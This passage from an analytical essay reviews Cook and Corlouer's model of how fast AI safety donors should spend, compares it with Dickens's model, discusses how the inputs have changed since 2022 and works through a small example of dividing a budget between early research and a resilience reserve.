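| Influence per dollar compared with 2015 | 60% in 2022, falling towards 2% |

Some of these values are rather favorable to early research. Cook guessed that 1 to 30% of research on current language models would still be useful if advanced AI took until 2050 to arrive, which implies a yearly loss of 3 to 12%. The spending model uses the low end of that yearly range, perhaps because some research doesn't depend on today's systems.

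Cook and Corlouer then varied the timelines and the difficulty of the problem. In the easy case, AI arriving in 2022 would have had a 25% chance of going well. The chance was 10% in the medium case and 4% in the hard one, and the success curve was also less steep. Each cell below gives the average share of the money to spend each year from 2022 to 2030, followed by the gain in U over spending 4% a year indefinitely, half on research and half on influence.

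| | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (gain 37.6%) | 18% (gain 18.4%) | 15% (gain 11.8%) |
| Medium | 30% (gain 39.3%) | 12% (gain 14.9%) | 10% (gain 12.0%) |
| Hard | 35% (gain 12.3%) | 8% (gain 5.85%) | 5 to 6.5% (gain 1.55%) |

Donors were then spending at most 3% a year, which was below the best rate in every case. The best schedules split the money about evenly between research and influence.

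The hard case has both the highest and the lowest spending rates because of the S-shaped curve. If AI is close, the funder can get past the flat part of the curve in time only by spending quickly. If AI is far away, the funder does better to let its money grow and reach the steep part later.

The gains are relative, so a 15% gain might raise the chance of success from 20% to 23%. With the standard inputs, having 50% more money improves the result by 22%, so a 15% gain from better timing is worth about as much as having a third more money.

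Cook later added a version that draws nearly all the inputs at random from plausible ranges and looks for a plan that does well across the draws. The best fixed spending rate was 4 to 6% a year. If the rate could change once, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These figures come from few draws, but a donor who is unsure of the inputs should probably give them more weight than the 35%, which is right only if AI is both close and hard to make safe.

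### Why a warning led to more spending beforehand

The main results assume that no warning comes. In a separate test, the funder learns six months in advance exactly when AI will arrive and can spend 10% of its money in that time. This raises U by 36%. A year's warning, with 20% of the money spent, raises it by 56%. The best schedule has the funder spend more before the warning rather than save more for it.

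Much of this result comes from the model's inputs. Cook and Corlouer expected that only a few highly skilled people, perhaps inside the leading company, could do useful research in the last months. They therefore made last-minute research proportional to money^0.05 × existing research^0.3. Doubling the money spent raises the output by less than 4%, while doubling the research already done raises it by 23%, so a warning makes earlier research more valuable. A better-prepared funder is also more likely to be near the steep part of the success curve when the warning comes.

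For the same reason, the 36% mostly measures the value of the warning and is weak evidence about the value of a large reserve. With these exponents, cutting research spending by 99% in the last six months would slow research in that period by only about a fifth. If funders could buy plenty of good AI labour then, the exponent should be much higher, and saving would look better.

The calculation is also flawed because the value of late spending relative to early spending depends on the unit of money, as Trammell pointed out. If research spending is $400 million a year and the unit is millions, 400^0.05 is 1.3 and 400^0.3 is 6.0, so the lower exponent makes late research much less productive, as intended. If the unit is billions, 0.4^0.05 is 0.96 and 0.4^0.3 is 0.76, so the lower exponent makes late research more productive. Cook replied that the model probably avoids this reversal because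 it uses millions, and proposed replacing the separate exponent with a simple multiplier. Cook later called the original method "subtly problematic" but hadn't recalculated the results.

The flaw doesn't affect the main results, which include no late spending. But Cook thinks early spending in those results is probably too high if there will be many good opportunities after a warning. The test suggested the opposite, so the model doesn't show whether a donor who expects a warning should spend more or less beforehand.

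### Why the two models disagree

The value placed on leftover money probably explains a good part of the gap. When Dickens gave it no value in an early draft, as Cook and Corlouer do, the funder spent a much larger share each decade, and sometimes spent everything at once around the decade of greatest risk. The better assumption depends on what a donor expects after AI arrives. Cook guesses that money probably won't be useful by then, because the most likely outcome is that humanity loses control or dies out, and even the good outcomes may look nothing like business as usual. Cook and Corlouer's objective better fits a donor whose main aim is to prevent a catastrophe.

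The models also assume different returns to spending. Dickens's funder can turn any sum into research instantly, so it loses nothing by waiting for the dangerous decade and then buying a lot at once. Cook and Corlouer's funder would waste most of its money by doing that, so it has to start earlier. It also has to buy influence before the price rises, whereas Dickens's funder can buy only research.

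The decade-long steps make the rates harder to compare. A funder that spent 35% of its remaining money each year and earned no return would spend almost 99% of its initial money in a decade. Dickens's model can represent that only as one decision to spend nearly everything.

### The authors' limits and readers' objections

Cook and Corlouer think the model's biggest weakness is that it leaves out safety research the funder doesn't pay for. This omission hardly matters if others do little research, but if they do a lot, the funder's schedule makes little difference. The problem is worst for long timelines, since others then have more time to contribute.

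The funder's spending also can't delay AI, for example by winning a law that slows development, or speed it up by drawing attention to the technology. Returns to spending stay constant, although in reality new organisations and more grantmakers could let a field use money better over time. Cook and Corlouer tried adding a steady flow of new donors and doubted that it would change the advice much.

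Treating all donors as one funder makes the mathematics manageable, but a donor who controls only part of the money has to predict what the others will do, as in Cotton-Barratt's models. Trammell wasn't sure whether the simplification was realistic enough for AI safety. Cook thinks it works fairly well because AI risk donors share a goal.

Another reader felt that spending so much more would clearly be a mistake, and tried to work out which assumption led to that result. The model assumes that useful projects never run out and only get gradually worse. In practice, funders might run out of good projects, and a reputation for wasting money could do real damage. This objection seems stronger against spending 35% than against spending 5%, since going from 3% to 5% would require far fewer new projects.

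Cook and Corlouer represent serial research by making each new result more expensive as results accumulate. This raised the best spending rate, but puzzlingly, so did the opposite assumption, that research gets cheaper. They hadn't expected the first result and left it for later work. The model also sets no minimum time for serial research, so it doesn't cover cases where five successive steps need five years.

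A second model in the same post surprised readers most. In it, the funder builds up capacity, such as skills, trust and money, and can use some of it for direct work that soon loses its value. Capacity grows by 40% a year at first and later by 20%. If the median forecast for AI's arrival is 2030, the funder should use 5 to 10% of its capacity a year on direct work. If the median is later, it should at first use no more than about 3% a year. In every case, the heaviest direct work begins after the most likely year for AI to arrive. One reader asked whether this showed the model was absurd.

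Waiting until after the most likely year of arrival can be reasonable, because on a log-normal curve that year comes well before the median. Cook and Corlouer's curve for the 2030 case peaks around 2024, with half the probability before 2030 and three quarters before 2040, so a funder could wait until after the peak and still probably be in time. Capacity also grows faster at that stage than the chance of arrival falls. But the curve gives very little probability to the first few years, and Cook and Corlouer accept that giving those years more would mean more direct work at the start.

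Dickens got a similar result when a reader asked about labour instead of money. If the field has 1% of the workers it needs, can increase their number by 20% a year, and expects AI around 2050, the model's schedule is for everyone to recruit and train until 2050 and only then do much research. Waiting looks so attractive because the workforce grows more than 150-fold by then. The shortage of supervisors makes such growth hard to believe, so the result is weak evidence for postponing research that long.

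### Inputs that have changed since 2022

The 2022 figures are out of date. Cook and Corlouer assumed that 15% of the wealth linked to effective altruism was available for AI risk, and more than half of that wealth belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried. His company, FTX, collapsed within weeks of the post. Cook planned to update the model for lower funding and shorter timelines but doesn't seem to have published a new version.

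Funding has since grown to an estimated $40 billion to almost $100 billion as of spring 2026, 10 to 25 times Cook and Corlouer's figure. When they tested a funder with ten times the money, it spent at a much higher rate and roughly doubled its chance of success. But even 5% of $100 billion is $5 billion a year, about five times what safety nonprofits were spending in the spring. A 35% rate looks unrealistic because there are too few people to choose grants and run projects.

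Timelines have shortened too. In October 2022 the forecasting site Metaculus had a median of 2040, and Cook and Corlouer's shortest case gave a 25% chance by 2027. The AI Futures Project now gives a 35 to 65% chance of AI that is better than top experts before 2028. Even the 2030 column is too slow for a donor who accepts that forecast. Ord's median of 2038 is close to the middle column's 2040, but it is only 12 years away, whereas 2040 was 18 years away in 2022.

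*How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) calculates how much a funder gains by correcting a mistaken forecast of AI's arrival, using two forecasts with medians of 2027 and 2039. A funder that switched from near certainty in the later forecast to near certainty in the earlier one could raise U by about 40% by changing its spending schedule, compared with about 20% for the opposite switch. Changing the schedule gained little or nothing if the funder shifted less than 10 percentage points of confidence from one forecast to the other. A funder that already took early arrival seriously therefore has little reason to recalculate after each new forecast.

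The steep fall in the price of AI labour is a more fundamental change, because Cook and Corlouer assume that AI progress has no effect on the price of research. They suggested that anyone who expects very capable AI tools could assume higher returns to research after a warning. Competition for influence has also grown now that the AI industry funds its own political campaigns, and this favours buying influence sooner. The return on saved money is disputed. The discussion for Forethought treats gains of 10 to 100 times as plausible, while Cook assumed 20% a year at the start.

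More money, shorter timelines and more expensive influence all raise the calculated spending rate, while cheap AI labour lowers it. Nobody seems to have rerun the model with all four changes.

### A small model with resilience in it

In both models, all the spending goes towards making AI itself go well, and none goes to resilience measures such as masks, backup food or software repairs. Both models also assume that spending produces results immediately. Under the waiting rule, a delay would bring spending forward while the hazard is rising.

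The following example is our own, with invented numbers, and shows how a donor might divide a budget between early research and a reserve for resilience. The donor has a budget *B*, spends *x* on research now and keeps *y* in reserve. The reserve grows by a factor *G* before a warning comes. With probability *q*, the warning is long enough for the donor to buy protection and have it in place. Returns diminish with the square root of spending, so the donor maximises

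√x + q × √(G × y), where x + y = B

At the best split, moving a dollar from one use to the other changes nothing:

1/(2√x) = q × √G/(2√y)

Rearranging gives y/x = q²G, and the best total value is √(B × (1 + q²G)). The table uses a budget of 100 and a reserve that grows by 30%.

| Chance that the reserve arrives in time (q) | Reserve | Early research | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 99 | 10.1 |
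| 0.5 | 25 | 75 | 11.5 |
| 0.9 | 51 | 49 | 14.3 |

The reserve depends strongly on *q* because *q* is squared in the ratio, so high returns don't fully make up for a low *q*. If the reserve grew tenfold but had a 10% chance of being useful, the donor should hold back only about 9% of the budget. *We need unhobbled donors* gives one reason *q* may be low: if timelines are short, new funders may not be ready to spend before the critical period.

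Readiness spending can raise *q*. Suppose the donor pays 5 for supplier contracts, tested designs and an approval process, and *q* rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The remaining 95 then produces a value of 13.2 instead of 11.5. That increase in *q* would be worth up to about 28 to the donor. In the earlier example of masks from new production lines, a faster decision raised *q* from 0.3 to 0.75, an increase that would be worth up to 35 here.

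A donor who thinks *q* is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9 should use the average, 0.5, and keep 25 in reserve. The resulting value is 8% below the best possible if *q* turns out to be 0.1, and 4% below if it is 0.9. If the donor instead plans for 0.9 and *q* is 0.1, the value is 22% below the best possible.

The example assumes that a dollar of research and a dollar of protection are equally useful at the same scale, that research is finished before the deadline, and that other donors' plans don't matter. The square root is also a guess. At a *q* of 0.5, the best reserve would be 29 instead of 25 with Cook and Corlouer's exponent of 0.3, and 8 with an exponent of 0.8, under which returns diminish slowly.

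The most important assumption is that the donor can buy protection only after the warning. Suppose instead that the donor can buy it today at the same price, that it has a 95% chance of being ready in time, and that it lasts until people need it. Splitting the budget today between research and protection then gives a value of 13.8, which is better than the reserve both when *q* is 0.5 and when readiness spending has raised *q* to 0.8. Keeping the whole resilience budget in reserve would be better only if *q* were above about 0.83. For respirators, which people can already buy and store, a donor would need to be very confident of the warning to justify waiting.
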